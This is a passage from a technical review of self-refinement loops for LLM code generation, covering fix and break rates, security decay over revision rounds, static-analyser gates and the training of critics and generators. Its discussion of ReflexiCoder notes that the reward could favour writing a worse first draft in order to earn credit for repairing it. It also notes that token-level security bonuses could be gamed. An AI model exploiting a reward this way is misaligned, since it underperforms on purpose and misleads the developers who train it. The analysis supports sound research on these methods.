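change = (1 − p) × f − p × b
```

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) calls f the recovery rate and b the harm rate, and reports both because different rates can produce the same overall change. A gain of two points may mean that the revision fixed 2% of the programs and broke none, or that it fixed 12% and broke 10%.

Prajapati and Mohite (2026), in *Two Calls Beat Five Agents*, give an extreme example. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, solved HumanEval's 164 problems in one call and reviewed its own solutions in a second. The first call produced 156 working programs. The second fixed 4 of the 8 failures, so f was 50%, but it broke 51 of the 156 working programs, so b was 32.7%:

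```
(1 − 0.951) × 0.50 − 0.951 × 0.327  =  0.024 − 0.311  =  −0.287
```

The score fell from 95.1% to 66.5%. With only eight failures to fix, even a perfect reviewer could have added just 4.9 points.

Most of the damage came from an instruction in the review prompt to always present the final function in a code block, which led the model to rewrite functions that already worked. On GSM8K's mathematics problems, the same two-call design fixed five answers and broke one. The second response averaged 39 tokens on GSM8K, compared with 807 on HumanEval, which suggests that the model mostly confirmed its mathematics answers instead of rewriting them.

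Prajapati and Mohite then added a *gate*, a check that skips the second call, the review, if the first response contains a complete code block. They also wrote a milder prompt, asking for a rewrite only if the model finds a concrete bug. The table shows how each change affected results on HumanEval.

| Second call | Programs fixed | Programs broken | Final score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate, forced rewrite | 4 | 51 | 66.5 |
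| No gate, no forced rewrite | 2 | 0 | 96.3 |
| Gate, forced rewrite | 0 | 1 | 94.5 |
| Gate, rewrite only for a concrete bug | 0 | 0 | 95.1 |

The gate protected the first drafts by skipping review for 163 of the 164 programs. It checks only whether the code block is complete, so at least seven of the eight faulty programs also went unreviewed. Removing the forced rewrite worked better because it prevented the damage and still allowed two fixes.

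Even that result doesn't prove that the review helps. At a starting score of 95.1%, a reviewer that fixes a quarter of the failures must break fewer than 1.3% of the working programs to raise the score. Even if none of 156 working programs breaks, the true breakage rate could be as high as 1.9%, at 95% confidence. The first drafts also scored surprisingly well for such a small model. In Arimbur's test, Qwen3 32B solved only 87.8% of the same problems on the first attempt, so the two experiments may have scored programs differently.

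### Regression errors

A *regression error* is a fault that a revision introduces into working code. *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, which traced such errors to critics' false alarms, also notes that Self-Refine works well for stylistic goals such as readability. A needless style change does little harm if the program still behaves the same way, but a needless repair can break a working program.

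*Reassessing One-Round Test-Time Refinement for Code Generation* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, compared Self-Refine with Self-Debug across seven models and three Python benchmarks. Both methods revised the same drafts once. Self-Refine lowered the share of correct programs in 16 of the 21 model-benchmark combinations, by up to 8.1 percentage points, and raised it in only four. Self-Debug, which used execution results, raised it in 16, by up to 9.6 points, and lowered it in none. Self-Debug rarely damaged correct drafts, probably because models are less likely to edit code after a successful run.

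The rule for stopping can matter as much as the feedback. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) tested loops of small models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and counted fixes and breakages in each of three rounds. When every program went through every round, breakages outnumbered fixes in 11 of the 12 rounds across four configurations, once by 22 programs, and equalled them in the other round. When the loop stopped as soon as a program succeeded, the number of solved problems rose with more rounds. Stopping early in effect sets b to zero for every program that the check correctly recognises as working.

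### From one round to many

If f and b stay the same from round to round, the share of working programs moves toward a fixed level:

```
p* = f / (f + b)
```

The score rises below this level, where fixes outnumber breakages, and falls above it. Each round closes a fraction f + b of the remaining gap, as long as f + b is at most 1. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) also treats both rates as constant, and *Correction and Corruption* (2026) describes a similar two-state model by Liu and Meng.

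With the rates from the forced-rewrite prompt, p* is about 60%, however good the first drafts are. A second round would have lowered the score only to about 62%, because most of the drop had already happened in the first.

Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, measured the two rates over much longer runs. They took 800 C++ programs that people had submitted to programming contests, some correct and some not, and had a model look for bugs and fix them for up to 100 turns. The model received no test results or record of its earlier changes. In one version of the experiment it rewrote the whole file each turn, and in the other it replaced one passage to fix the most important bug. The table gives the rates per turn, in percent, when the models always chose the most likely next token.

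| Model and type of edit | Started correct: fixed | Started correct: broken | Started wrong: fixed | Started wrong: broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one passage | 6.2 | 29.3 | 2.3 | 26.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whole file | 4.0 | 16.5 | 10.1 | 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one passage | 4.1 | 42.4 | 0.4 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, whole file | 1.6 | 9.9 | 1.9 | 6.3 |

In seven of the eight comparisons, the models broke working code at a higher rate than they fixed faulty code. Small edits did more damage than full rewrites. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest this is because a single replacement can require matching changes elsewhere, while a full rewrite lets the model keep the program's logic consistent.

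The rates also show a weakness in the formula. For Gemini with whole-file edits, p* is 20% for programs that started correct and 58% for those that started wrong. These limits would be the same if f and b were constant across programs. Some programs are evidently easier to fix or break than others, so the formula explains why a score rises or falls better than it predicts where the score will settle.

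Many of these runs never reached a version that the model accepted. Instead, the model ended up repeatedly making and undoing the same change. Some runs alternated between a working program and a broken one, so stopping after a fixed number of rounds would return one or the other depending on whether that number was odd or even.

Wang-Lin and colleagues also found a direction in Qwen's internal activations that tracked the model's assessment of whether code was buggy. Pushing the activations away from that direction stopped all edits. Like the gate on HumanEval, this reduced damage by giving up repairs, preserving every correct program but fixing none of the faulty ones.

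### Rounds with a reliable check

A loop that keeps every program that passes its tests can't lose those successes, but further repairs eventually add little. Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Is Three the Magic Number?*, testing four existing tools and a simple chat baseline, each with three models and up to ten repairs. The tasks were writing code, writing tests and translating between programming languages. The first three or four repairs produced most of the gain, and further improvement was close to zero soon after the fifth to seventh.

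How quickly the gains shrank depended mainly on the tool and its feedback. INTERVENOR, which turns compiler messages into repair instructions, increased the number of completed tasks by 6.7% at the first repair and by less than 2% at each later one. The chat baseline, which wrote tests for existing software, improved for longer, with completed tasks more than tripling at the first repair, nearly doubling at the second and still rising by 12.7% at the fourth. Kiecker and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so the small later gains are uncertain.

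*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* found a similar pattern with GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first repair attempt produced 53% of the total gain in the share of tests passed. The models sometimes anchored so strongly on a wrong program that they returned it for ten attempts. This happened with about 38% of the programs they never repaired when the prompt contained only the critique, and about 49% when it contained the full history of earlier attempts.

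Showing the model the full history of drafts didn't raise the recovery rate, and on the hardest benchmark it lowered the rate by 7.5 points. This favours showing the actor only the latest draft, as INDICT does, over showing every draft, as Self-Refine does. A failed program was also 36 times as likely to recover if another first draft for the same task had passed. Repair therefore rescued many tasks that a fresh attempt might also have solved.

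### INDICT over five rounds

Le and colleagues plotted scores by round for CommandR and CodeLlama 13B. Both models improved clearly and consistently with INDICT, but their scores leveled off sooner without external tools. Without tools, the critics can draw only on the model's own knowledge, so they may have little new to add after a round or two, whereas a search prompted by a revised draft can still find new information. Even so, in the tool ablation, tools raised these two models' scores by no more than 1.5 points on either measure.

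The curves show averages, so they don't show how many programs got worse from round to round. A rise of five points could come from a critic that made few programs worse, or from one that made many worse but fixed even more.

Le and colleagues tested INDICT outside programming by running it with Llama 3 8B on complex problems from many fields, which a GPT model had written for the CAMEL benchmark. GPT-3.5 preferred at least 70% of the revised answers to the model's direct answers, for both safety and helpfulness, but the scores fell slightly after the fourth round. Le and colleagues call the drop minor and recommend further study. It could be chance, or the answers may already have been good enough that further revision was more likely to make them worse than better.

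*Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (Datta, Aljohani and Do, 2025) gives more detail on security by round. Five code models wrote programs for 1,404 tasks from a corrected version of CyberSecEval's Instruct set, then revised them three times. The average share of secure programs rose from 70.7% to 76.7% after the first round of revision, 78.4% after the second and 79.4% after the third.

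Results for the strongest model, a 32B version of Qwen2.5-Coder, show why the gains shrank. In the first round, the model repaired nearly 8% of all its programs and introduced weaknesses into less than 1%, which corresponds to an f of nearly 30% and a b of about 1%. At those rates, the second round would have added about 5 points, but it added 2.6 because the model had already repaired the easier weaknesses. By the third round, regressions across the models had risen to around 1–2% of programs.

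Datta and colleagues used the same detector to guide the revisions and score them, which INDICT did not, so the gains may be inflated. They also didn't test whether the revised programs still worked.

### Evidence that security can decay

INDICT and the Reflexion experiment started from new drafts, many of them insecure. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (Shukla, Joshi and Syed, 2025) started from ten secure programs. GPT-4o revised each program for ten rounds under each of four kinds of request, one of which asked for better security, producing 400 versions. Shukla and colleagues report 37.6% more critical vulnerabilities after five rounds.

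This figure is hard to interpret because it appears only in the paper's abstract. A percentage increase also requires a starting count above zero, so if the original programs had no critical vulnerabilities, the comparison must be with some later version.

The paper's total of 387 vulnerabilities also seems too low for its averages, which rise from 2.1 per version in the early rounds to 6.2 in the late ones. Even at 2.1 per version, 400 versions would contain 840 vulnerabilities. The figures could be consistent if the total counts each vulnerability once, when it first appears, while the averages count every vulnerability present in each version. The 40 series of revisions would then have gained an average of almost ten vulnerabilities each, which is compatible with about six remaining near the end.

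Requests for better security made up a quarter of the experiment but accounted for only 38 of the 387 vulnerabilities, or about 10%. Asking for security therefore helped a great deal compared with the other requests, but it didn't make revision safe, because only 27% of the security-focused rounds improved security. Shukla and colleagues recommend at most three rounds in a row without human review.

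In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 24 Python and Java programs, each of which began with working protections and a set of tests. GPT-4o produced 96 chains of ten successive revisions, each chain meant to add features, improve performance, strengthen security or follow a vague request for improvement. By the last round, 43.7% of the chains had more Semgrep alerts than at the start.

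The share was highest for new features, at 52.8%, and lowest for security requests, at 28.6%. Some increase is natural when a program gains features, because every new function can contain new faults even if all the old protections remain. The percentages don't quite fit the design, since the four shares average 41.0% and none is possible with 24 chains, so they probably come from a different count.

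The 43.7% covers alerts of every severity and doesn't include how many chains improved. When Chen, Bian and colleagues counted only serious alerts in a test of three models, far fewer chains became worse, at 10.5% with GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% with DeepSeek-V3. The average number of serious alerts per program rose by 0.13 with GPT-5-Nano, barely changed with Claude and fell by 0.13 with DeepSeek. Repeated revision therefore made some programs less secure but didn't reliably raise the number of serious alerts.

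A low risk per round accumulates over repeated rounds. With GPT-5-Nano, 96.9% of single revisions added no serious alerts. If the rounds were independent, 27% of ten-round chains would include at least one revision that added serious alerts.

### Weaknesses that an analyser can't detect

One defence is to run a static analyser after every round and reject any revision that adds an alert. This catches new dangerous code, but it can miss when a revision removes a protection, because the analyser's rules match patterns present in the program.

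Suppose a helpfulness critic's feedback calls for IPv6 support in the repaired ping function, and the actor responds by deleting the host-name check. IPv6 addresses now work, and the ordinary tests pass. The function still uses an argument list, so a rule that searches for `shell=True` finds nothing. But ping will again treat a host name that begins with a hyphen as an option.

Chen, Bian and colleagues call this *latent security degradation*. To measure it, they had another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, list the security weaknesses in each program before and after the ten rounds. They required it to give line numbers and defect types, and did not use it to accept or reject revisions. The table compares several defences, all used with GPT-5-Nano. A chain counts as worse if it ends with more weaknesses than it began with.

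| Defence | Worse by serious Semgrep alerts (%) | Worse by hidden weaknesses (%) | Lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 12.5 | 71,998 |
| Security advice in the prompt | 9.4 | 10.4 | 54,263 |
| Self-Refine | 11.5 | 10.4 | 91,086 |
| Gate with tests | 10.4 | 22.9 | 40,977 |
| Gate with Semgrep | 0.0 | 20.8 | 71,348 |
| Gate with both | 0.0 | 12.5 | 39,590 |
| SCAFFOLD-CEGIS | 0.0 | 2.1 | 58,216 |

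The Semgrep gate eliminated increases in serious alerts, but the share of chains with more hidden weaknesses rose from 12.5% to 20.8%. Chen, Bian and colleagues suggest that the model treated a clean scan as proof of safety and attempted larger changes. Their data don't support this well, since the number of changed lines was almost the same with and without the gate. Alternatively, the gate may select for hidden weaknesses. It rejects revisions with visible faults, so the model's later attempts pass only if they are sound or the rules miss their faults.

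The increase may also be chance. The percentages are consistent with 96 chains per defence, which would mean 20 chains with the gate compared with 12 with no defence, a difference of about 1.6 standard errors. The results for the other gates don't show a clear cause either. Hidden weaknesses were most common with the tests-only gate, which used no analyser, and the combined gate had the same rate as no defence. The experiment is good evidence that an analyser gate can hide a problem, but weak evidence that it makes the problem worse.

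SCAFFOLD-CEGIS adds protection for the code that keeps the program secure. Before each revision, it marks this code with *anchors*. It looks for functions with names such as `validate_` or `sanitize_`, for checks that lie between user input and a dangerous operation, and for known protective patterns such as database queries that keep data separate from commands. It accepts a revision only if all of the following hold:

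- The program passes its tests.
- Semgrep finds no additional serious weaknesses.
- The change stays within a size limit.
- The important anchors are still in place.

In the ping function, the host-name check could be an anchor. The actor could still add IPv6 support by extending the check or proposing an equivalent replacement, but the system would reject a revision that just deleted the check.

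With SCAFFOLD-CEGIS, only two of the 96 chains ended with more hidden weaknesses. That is about four standard errors better than the Semgrep gate and nearly three better than no defence. Less editing can't explain the result, because the combined gate changed fewer lines and did worse. The ablation results don't include hidden weaknesses, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from the anchors.

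The measure also favours the method, because the reviewer counts missing protective code as a weakness and the anchors forbid removing it. In one published case, the model deleted an input-validation function from a program whose database queries were still safe against SQL injection. This removed a second layer of defence but may not have made the program exploitable. In another, the model added an administrator shortcut that bypassed the permission checks, which is plainly dangerous. Running attacks against the final programs would distinguish these cases better than a second model's review of the code.

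Protection also reduced the share of requested changes completed, from 100% in the unprotected loop to 77.1% in SCAFFOLD-CEGIS. Without its record of earlier failures, SCAFFOLD-CEGIS completed only 66.2%. The record raised the success rate of retries after a rejection from 23.2% to 52.7%.

### Why INDICT improved while other loops decayed

The starting code explains much of the difference. Suppose, for illustration, that each round fixes 30% of insecure programs and breaks 3% of secure ones. After one round, the share of secure programs would rise from 68% to about 76% in a set of new drafts, but fall from 100% to 97% in a set that was entirely secure.

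| Rounds | New drafts, secure (%) | Secure programs, still secure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 75.6 | 97.0 |
| 3 | 84.0 | 93.6 |
| 5 | 87.8 | 92.1 |
| 10 | 90.5 | 91.1 |

The same loop would look successful in the first case and dangerous in the second. INDICT is close to the first case, since 68.2% of CommandR's programs on Instruct were secure before review. The experiments that found decay are close to the second.

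INDICT and the decay experiments also had different aims. INDICT's task stays the same in every round, so all the criticism can go toward doing that task better. The decay experiments mostly asked for new features, faster code or unspecified improvements, and each request encouraged the model to rewrite or remove existing code. They also had no separate safety critic to flag unsafe changes. Requests for security led to less decay in both experiments, which suggests that INDICT's safety critic helps protect the code. Some decay still occurred, so a focus on security isn't enough to prevent it when the program is already secure.

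INDICT's revisions may also have deleted checks unnoticed, since its rule-based detector would miss any deletion that left no suspicious pattern behind. New drafts have fewer protections to lose than the programs that Chen, Bian and colleagues selected, but a third-round revision could still remove a check that the first round had added. How often this happened can't be determined from INDICT's published scores.

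### When to stop

Another round is worth running only while the expected net gain justifies the time and compute it takes. A developer can estimate that gain on a sample of tasks with trustworthy tests by counting the programs that each round fixes and breaks. For security, Datta and colleagues similarly recommend running one round by default, continuing only for programs that are still insecure, and stopping when the net gain becomes small or the number of regressions approaches the number of repairs.

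Individual programs need their own rules, because most of them should leave the loop before the average stops improving. The following version of the basic loop includes the safeguards that the experiments support:

```
y = actor(x)                            # draft
repeat at most n times:
    c = critic(x, y)                    # review
    if c names no concrete fault:
        return y
    z = actor(x, y, c)                  # proposed revision
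    if z repeats an earlier version:
        return y, or start afresh from x
    if z passes every test that y passed
       and keeps y's security checks:
        y = z                           # accept
return y
```

The critic must be free to find nothing wrong, and the actor must be free to leave the program unchanged after a review. If a revision is rejected, the previous version stays in place, and the next prompt should include the reason for the rejection. Comparing each revision with all the earlier versions catches cycles as well as exact copies. When either appears, a fresh draft is probably a better use of the budget than another repair.

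The helpfulness review can reasonably end once the code passes its functional tests, but the safety review needs separate evidence, such as a security test or a specific weakness the critic can identify in the code. Without such evidence, the results support limiting security refinement to one or two rounds. For working code, three or four repairs guided by reliable tests achieve most of the gain.

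If the starting program is already secure, the safety critic has almost nothing to fix, and a general request to improve the program puts every existing protection at risk. A developer can instead add a new feature by running the loop for that feature alone, with the existing security checks locked, and stopping when the feature passes its tests and the changed lines have had a security review.

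## Training the critic or the generator

Most of the loops described so far rely on prompts alone, so a critic that tends to invent faults will keep doing so on every new task. Training can change that tendency. In *reinforcement learning*, a model generates many outputs, and training makes those with a high score, or *reward*, more likely. This works well for programs, which tests can score automatically, but critiques have no reference answers to score them against.

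One way to train a critic is to have people write or grade critiques. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* puts OpenAI's 2024 CriticGPT in this group and argues that the need for human annotation limits how far such methods can scale. A critic also has to balance catching real bugs against raising false alarms, because objecting more often usually increases both.

### Rewarding a critique for the revision it produces

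CTRL, the method in that paper, scores a critique by its effect on the code. One training step works as follows:

1. The generator, Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters, writes a program for a contest problem.
2. The critic, which starts as a copy of the same model, writes an analysis, some suggestions and a verdict of correct or incorrect. Its prompt forbids it to give the solution directly.
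3. The generator revises the program with the critique in its prompt.
4. A sandbox runs the problem's tests on the revision. The critic's reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

Training updates only the critic's weights. The generator stays fixed, and test results on its revised programs measure the quality of the critiques. The critic earns no reward when a false alarm leads the generator to break a working program. CodeRL's critic also learned from test outcomes, but it predicted them and gave no written advice.

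Useful critiques are rare at first, so CTRL begins with supervised fine-tuning. The system runs each draft and turns the result into a hint. For a partly correct program, the hint contains a failing input with the expected and actual outputs. For a program that fails every test, the hint is to start over. The model writes a critique with the hint in its prompt, and the critic then learns to produce the same critique without the hint. The training set has 18,820 problems.

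The reinforcement learning stage uses a method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The critic writes eight critiques of the same draft, the generator makes one revision from each, and training compares the results within the group:

```
advantage of critique i = ( R_i − mean of the group ) / standard deviation of the group
```

Suppose two of the eight revisions pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the two critiques that led to passing revisions get an advantage of about +1.7 and the other six get about −0.6. Training makes the two successful critiques more likely and the others less likely. If all eight revisions pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the critic learns nothing from that draft.

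### What CTRL gained

The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of hard contest problems, with Qwen2.5-Coder as the generator. Its first drafts passed 7.88% of the time. No critic had access to test results. The last column is the share of programs broken divided by the share that worked at the start.

| Critic | Rounds | Passed (%) | Fixed (% of all programs) | Broken (% of all programs) | Broken (% of working drafts) |
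|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen | 1 | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 | 23 |
| CTRL, supervised stage only | 1 | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 | 38 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 10.67 | 4.85 | 2.06 | 26 |
| CTRL | 1 | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 | 11 |
| Untrained Qwen | 5 | 9.21 | 3.76 | 2.42 | 31 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 12.48 | 7.03 | 2.42 | 31 |
| CTRL | 5 | 16.24 | 9.21 | 0.85 | 11 |

After supervised training, the critic's feedback fixed more programs but also broke more, so the pass rate was the same as with the untrained critic. Reinforcement learning then increased the number fixed and reduced the number broken. With one round of revision, the fully trained critic matched the 11.76% pass rate that untrained Qwen reached with the test results in its prompt. Training therefore helped the critic about as much as seeing test results helped an untrained one.

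The trained critic led the generator to break about one in nine of the programs that initially worked. The paper reports the figure as 0.85% of initially correct programs, but the pass rates only add up if it is 0.85% of all programs, few of which worked at first.

The headline "106.1% relative improvement" is a rise from 7.88% to 16.24%, or 8.36 points, after five rounds on the benchmark with the lowest starting score. Five rounds added 2.85 points on LiveCodeBench and 0.85 on MBPP+. The 106.1% figure also compares the score after generating six programs with the score after generating one. The 7-point lead over the untrained critic is a fairer measure of the training, because both critics had the same generator and the same number of rounds.

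On MBPP+, where 77.8% of the drafts already worked, the main benefit of training the critic was avoiding harmful revisions. Five rounds with GPT-4o as the critic lowered the score by 3.2 points, and five with untrained Qwen lowered it by 1.8.

Evidence that the critic can help a stronger generator is mixed. With GPT-4o writing the code, five rounds of critique and revision with the trained critic raised the CodeContests score from 20.61% to 25.45%, while GPT-4o's critiques of its own code left the score unchanged. But on LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o scored 34.11% with the trained critic and 35.54% with the untrained one. The trained critic's average lead comes mostly from CodeContests.

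The trained critic also recommended larger rewrites. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between revision and draft averaged 0.31 with CTRL and 0.48 with the untrained critic, so training may have reduced anchoring to the draft. The new programs could be slow, and on LiveCodeBench the share that timed out rose from 10.5% to 16.6%. In one example, the program had to count the substrings of a binary string that contain at most k zeros or at most k ones. The draft made one efficient pass for each digit and added the two counts, so it counted some substrings twice. The critic recommended checking every substring, which gives the right count but takes much longer on large inputs.

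### Training the generator to judge code

A separate critic adds model calls to every request, so several teams have tried to build the critic's skill into the model that writes the code. In *RefineCoder*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use critiques as training examples. Their model writes five answers to each training question, and a larger model ranks them against the existing answer. A new answer that wins replaces the existing one. Otherwise, the larger model criticises the best attempt, and the training example becomes that attempt, the critique and the better answer. Three cycles raised the average pass rate of two models with about 7 billion parameters by 2.4 and 3.0 points.

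*Critique-Coder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) mixes two kinds of task in reinforcement learning. In 80% of the tasks, the model writes a program and its reward is the share of tests passed. In the other 20%, it receives a problem with a finished program and must judge whether the program is correct. The reward is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Unlike CTRL's reward, it does not depend on the advice in the critique, so a correct verdict with a useless explanation still gets a reward of 1.

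The table shows how the share of judging tasks affected Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. The average covers LiveCodeBench and four other coding scores.

| Training | LiveCodeBench v5 (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 54.2 | 44.8 |
| Writing tasks only | 56.6 | 45.7 |
| 20% judging tasks | 59.0 | 47.2 |
| 50% judging tasks | 56.0 | 46.2 |
| Judging tasks only | 56.6 | 44.5 |

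The mixed model, trained on both writing and judging tasks, scored 4.8 points above the base model on LiveCodeBench, but ordinary training on writing tasks alone produced half of that gain. Ruan and colleagues also used LiveCodeBench to choose which version of the model to keep, which biases that score upward. The mixed model's average lead of 1.5 points over ordinary training is a more cautious estimate of the benefit of adding judging tasks. The model trained only on judging tasks matched the ordinarily trained one on LiveCodeBench but scored lower on average, probably because it had stopped practising complete solutions.

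Training a model to judge solutions didn't make it a reliable reviewer of finished code. Ruan and colleagues had the trained 4B model write ten solutions per problem and judge each one 64 times. Picking the solution with the most favourable verdicts brought no improvement. They argue that the training helps the model check its reasoning before it answers. If so, the benefit appears in the first draft, and a later self-review would add little.

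### Training the whole cycle of draft and correction

Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *ReflexiCoder*, train a model to draft, reflect and correct within a single response. They started from Qwen3-8B. Tests score every answer during training, but afterwards the model works without tests or an interpreter. Slightly simplified, the reward is:

```
R    = F + F × P(n) × ( 0.5 × T + E(n) )
E(n) = A / n  +  ( r_n − r_0 ) / max(1, n − 1)
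```

F is 1 if the response has the required format and 0 otherwise. P(n) reduces the reward when the number of reflections, n, exceeds five. T includes 1 if the final answer passes every test, plus smaller additions for improvements along the way and deductions for regressions. E(n) rewards efficiency using A, which is 1 if the final answer reaches a set quality, and r_0 and r_n, the test scores of the first and last answers.

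Under this formula, a draft that is correct from the start and stays correct after one reflection earns an E of 1, whereas a draft that fails every test and is then fully repaired earns 2. The reward as written can therefore favour a bad draft followed by a good one. The model doesn't seem to have learned to write bad drafts in general, because its score for single answers rose sharply. But that score was measured without the reflection prompt, so it doesn't rule out worse first drafts when the prompt is present.

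On LiveCodeBench, the base model scored 37.75%. The trained model scored 52.21% with a single answer and 54.12% with reflection switched on, so nearly nine tenths of the gain came without any visible reflection. Across seven benchmark scores, reflection added 0.2 to 1.9 points. As with Critique-Coder, training on correction mostly improved the first answer.

Part of the gain came from reinforcement learning in general. A version with a simple pass-or-fail reward scored 5.2 points lower than ReflexiCoder on average over three hard benchmarks, so the detailed reward also seems to help. However, ReflexiCoder didn't learn to adjust its effort to the problem. It reflected exactly once on all 164 HumanEval tasks and on 1,139 of 1,140 BigCodeBench tasks. This is unsurprising because the A / n term is largest at one reflection.

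On HumanEval, the average response fell from 4,170 tokens for the base model to 2,215 for the trained model with reflection, mainly because the reasoning became shorter. Shorter reasoning may also explain part of the trained model's higher scores. On the two benchmarks with published token counts, the longest responses stopped at about 16,384 tokens, half the limit that Ruan and colleagues allowed, so the base model may have run out of tokens on some problems.

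The LiveCodeBench scores in Critique-Coder and ReflexiCoder can't be compared directly. Critique-Coder reports 57.5% for Qwen3-8B before training and ReflexiCoder reports 37.75%, a gap larger than either method's gain.

### Fine-tuning and INDICT together

Le and colleagues tested whether INDICT still helps a model that has already been fine-tuned. They used versions of CodeLlama 7B that CodeUltraFeedback, a 2024 project, had fine-tuned on a large set of annotated coding preferences. One kind of tuning trains the model to imitate good answers, and the other, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. They tested on a fifth of the CyberSecEval benchmark, with the same measures as in INDICT's ablations.

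| Version of CodeLlama 7B | Safety (%) | Helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.3 | 50.0 |
| Tuned by imitation | 58.5 | 49.9 |
| Tuned by DPO | 62.7 | 56.0 |
| Tuned by both | 63.9 | 57.9 |
| Original model with INDICT | 65.3 | 62.1 |
| Tuned by both, with INDICT | 74.9 | 72.4 |

INDICT leads the best tuned model by 1.4 points for safety and 4.2 for helpfulness, differences too small to establish which is better. But the combination beats INDICT alone by about ten points on each measure, more than three standard errors.

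Tuning alone raised safety by 7.6 points, INDICT alone by 9.0, and the two together by 18.6, roughly the sum of the separate gains. These gains don't appear to overlap, unlike those from MACGen's advisor and reviewer. The tuned model may write drafts with different faults from those the critics catch, or it may be a better critic, since it plays every role. Testing a tuned actor with untuned critics, and an untuned actor with tuned critics, would separate these explanations.

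For a developer who can do both, the result favours tuning first and then using a loop. But it comes from one small model from 2023, and neither measure shows whether the code works. Le and colleagues also couldn't include SafeCoder, a method that tunes models for security, partly because its trained models weren't available.

### Rewards for secure code

CTRL, Critique-Coder and ReflexiCoder all take their rewards from functional tests, so the rewards don't account for security. The first draft of the ping function would pass ordinary tests despite its injection flaw, so a critique that misses the flaw would earn CTRL's critic the same reward as one that leads to a repair. If all eight revisions pass, every advantage is zero and training gives the critic no signal about `shell=True`. If a security repair breaks a test, as the ban on IPv6 addresses could, training makes the critic less likely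 to recommend that repair. A critic trained this way could therefore become worse at security while its pass rates improve. The CTRL paper lists safety as a direction for future work.

Work on security rewards has made more progress with generators. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes SecCoderX, which needs tasks likely to elicit a weakness in a model's code and a fast way to detect that weakness. It derives both from existing collections of real vulnerabilities.

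To create the tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro takes vulnerable code, proposes projects in which such code might occur, and writes programming requests likely to provoke the same fault. This produced 24,000 requests covering 24 CWE categories and five languages. To score the answers, Wu, Du and colleagues trained an 8B *reward model* to explain what a program does, consider possible weaknesses and give a verdict. Its input includes the CWE weakness to look for. On four detection benchmarks, it caught 81% of the vulnerable programs on average, and 59% of its alarms were correct.

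An empty program has no vulnerabilities, so the reward also has to protect function. SecCoderX has no tests for its 24,000 tasks and instead compares each new program with the one the model wrote before training:

```
r = format + vul + len + vul × len × (1 + sim)
```

The format score is 1 for a properly marked code block, and vul is 2 if the reward model classifies the program as secure and 0 otherwise. The length score, len, is 1 if the program is no more than 30% shorter or 50% longer than the original. It falls to −2 for larger changes, with a milder penalty for moderate cuts. The sim score measures structural similarity from 0 to 1. The total reward is 7.6 for a secure program of similar length with a similarity of 0.8, 2 for an insecure program of the same length, and −3 for an empty one.

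The table shows results before and after training. The joint score counts each secure program in proportion to how well it works.

| Model | Benchmark | Secure (%) | Function (%) | Joint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | CyberSecEval | 64.5 → 73.6 | 36.3 → 38.6 | 21.0 → 25.8 |
| CodeLlama 7B | CWEval | 23.5 → 24.4 | 42.5 → 44.9 | 19.0 → 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | CyberSecEval | 62.4 → 68.7 | 45.6 → 45.5 | 26.5 → 29.5 |
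| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | CWEval | 32.8 → 42.0 | 59.1 → 56.5 | 30.4 → 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | CyberSecEval | 61.5 → 69.4 | 54.3 → 56.5 | 32.0 → 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | CWEval | 33.6 → 38.7 | 60.2 → 56.1 | 32.9 → 34.3 |

The paper claims a gain of about 10% in the joint score, but this is a relative gain. Averaged over the two benchmarks, the models gained 2.0 to 3.5 points. Two of the three models gained more on CyberSecEval, which has the weaker measures because it relies on a rule-based detector for security and a judge model for functionality. CWEval runs real tests but has only 119 tasks, and the changes there amount to a loss of about one task for CodeLlama and gains of about five and two for the Qwen models.

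Still, SecCoderX avoided the heavy losses in functionality seen with earlier training methods. When Wu, Du and colleagues applied SafeCoder to Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, the model's CyberSecEval security score rose to 67.9%, but its function score fell from 54.3% to 39.4%. Fine-tuning for security, like using a safety critic, can evidently make generated code less likely to work.

The ablation supports the security reward more clearly than the similarity term. Removing the security reward lowered the 7B Qwen model's joint score by 2.6 points. Removing the similarity term lowered its function score by 5.6 points but raised its security score by 2.0, and the joint score was slightly higher than with the full reward.

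*Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) rewards individual tokens. A teacher model marks the parts of a program that implement protections. Each marked token earns a fixed bonus, while vulnerabilities incur a penalty based on their number and severity. In the ping function, the argument list could earn credit even if another line had a fault. A fixed bonus per token could encourage unnecessary protective code unless another part of the reward limits it.

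*SecureCodeRL* (2026) adds a function score and a security score, with partial credit for programs that parse, run or print something. In its small pilot, the share of programs with valid syntax rose from 45% to 60%, but only 5% passed even one test. The analyser Bandit found no problems in any of the programs, so the pilot couldn't show whether the security reward had an effect.

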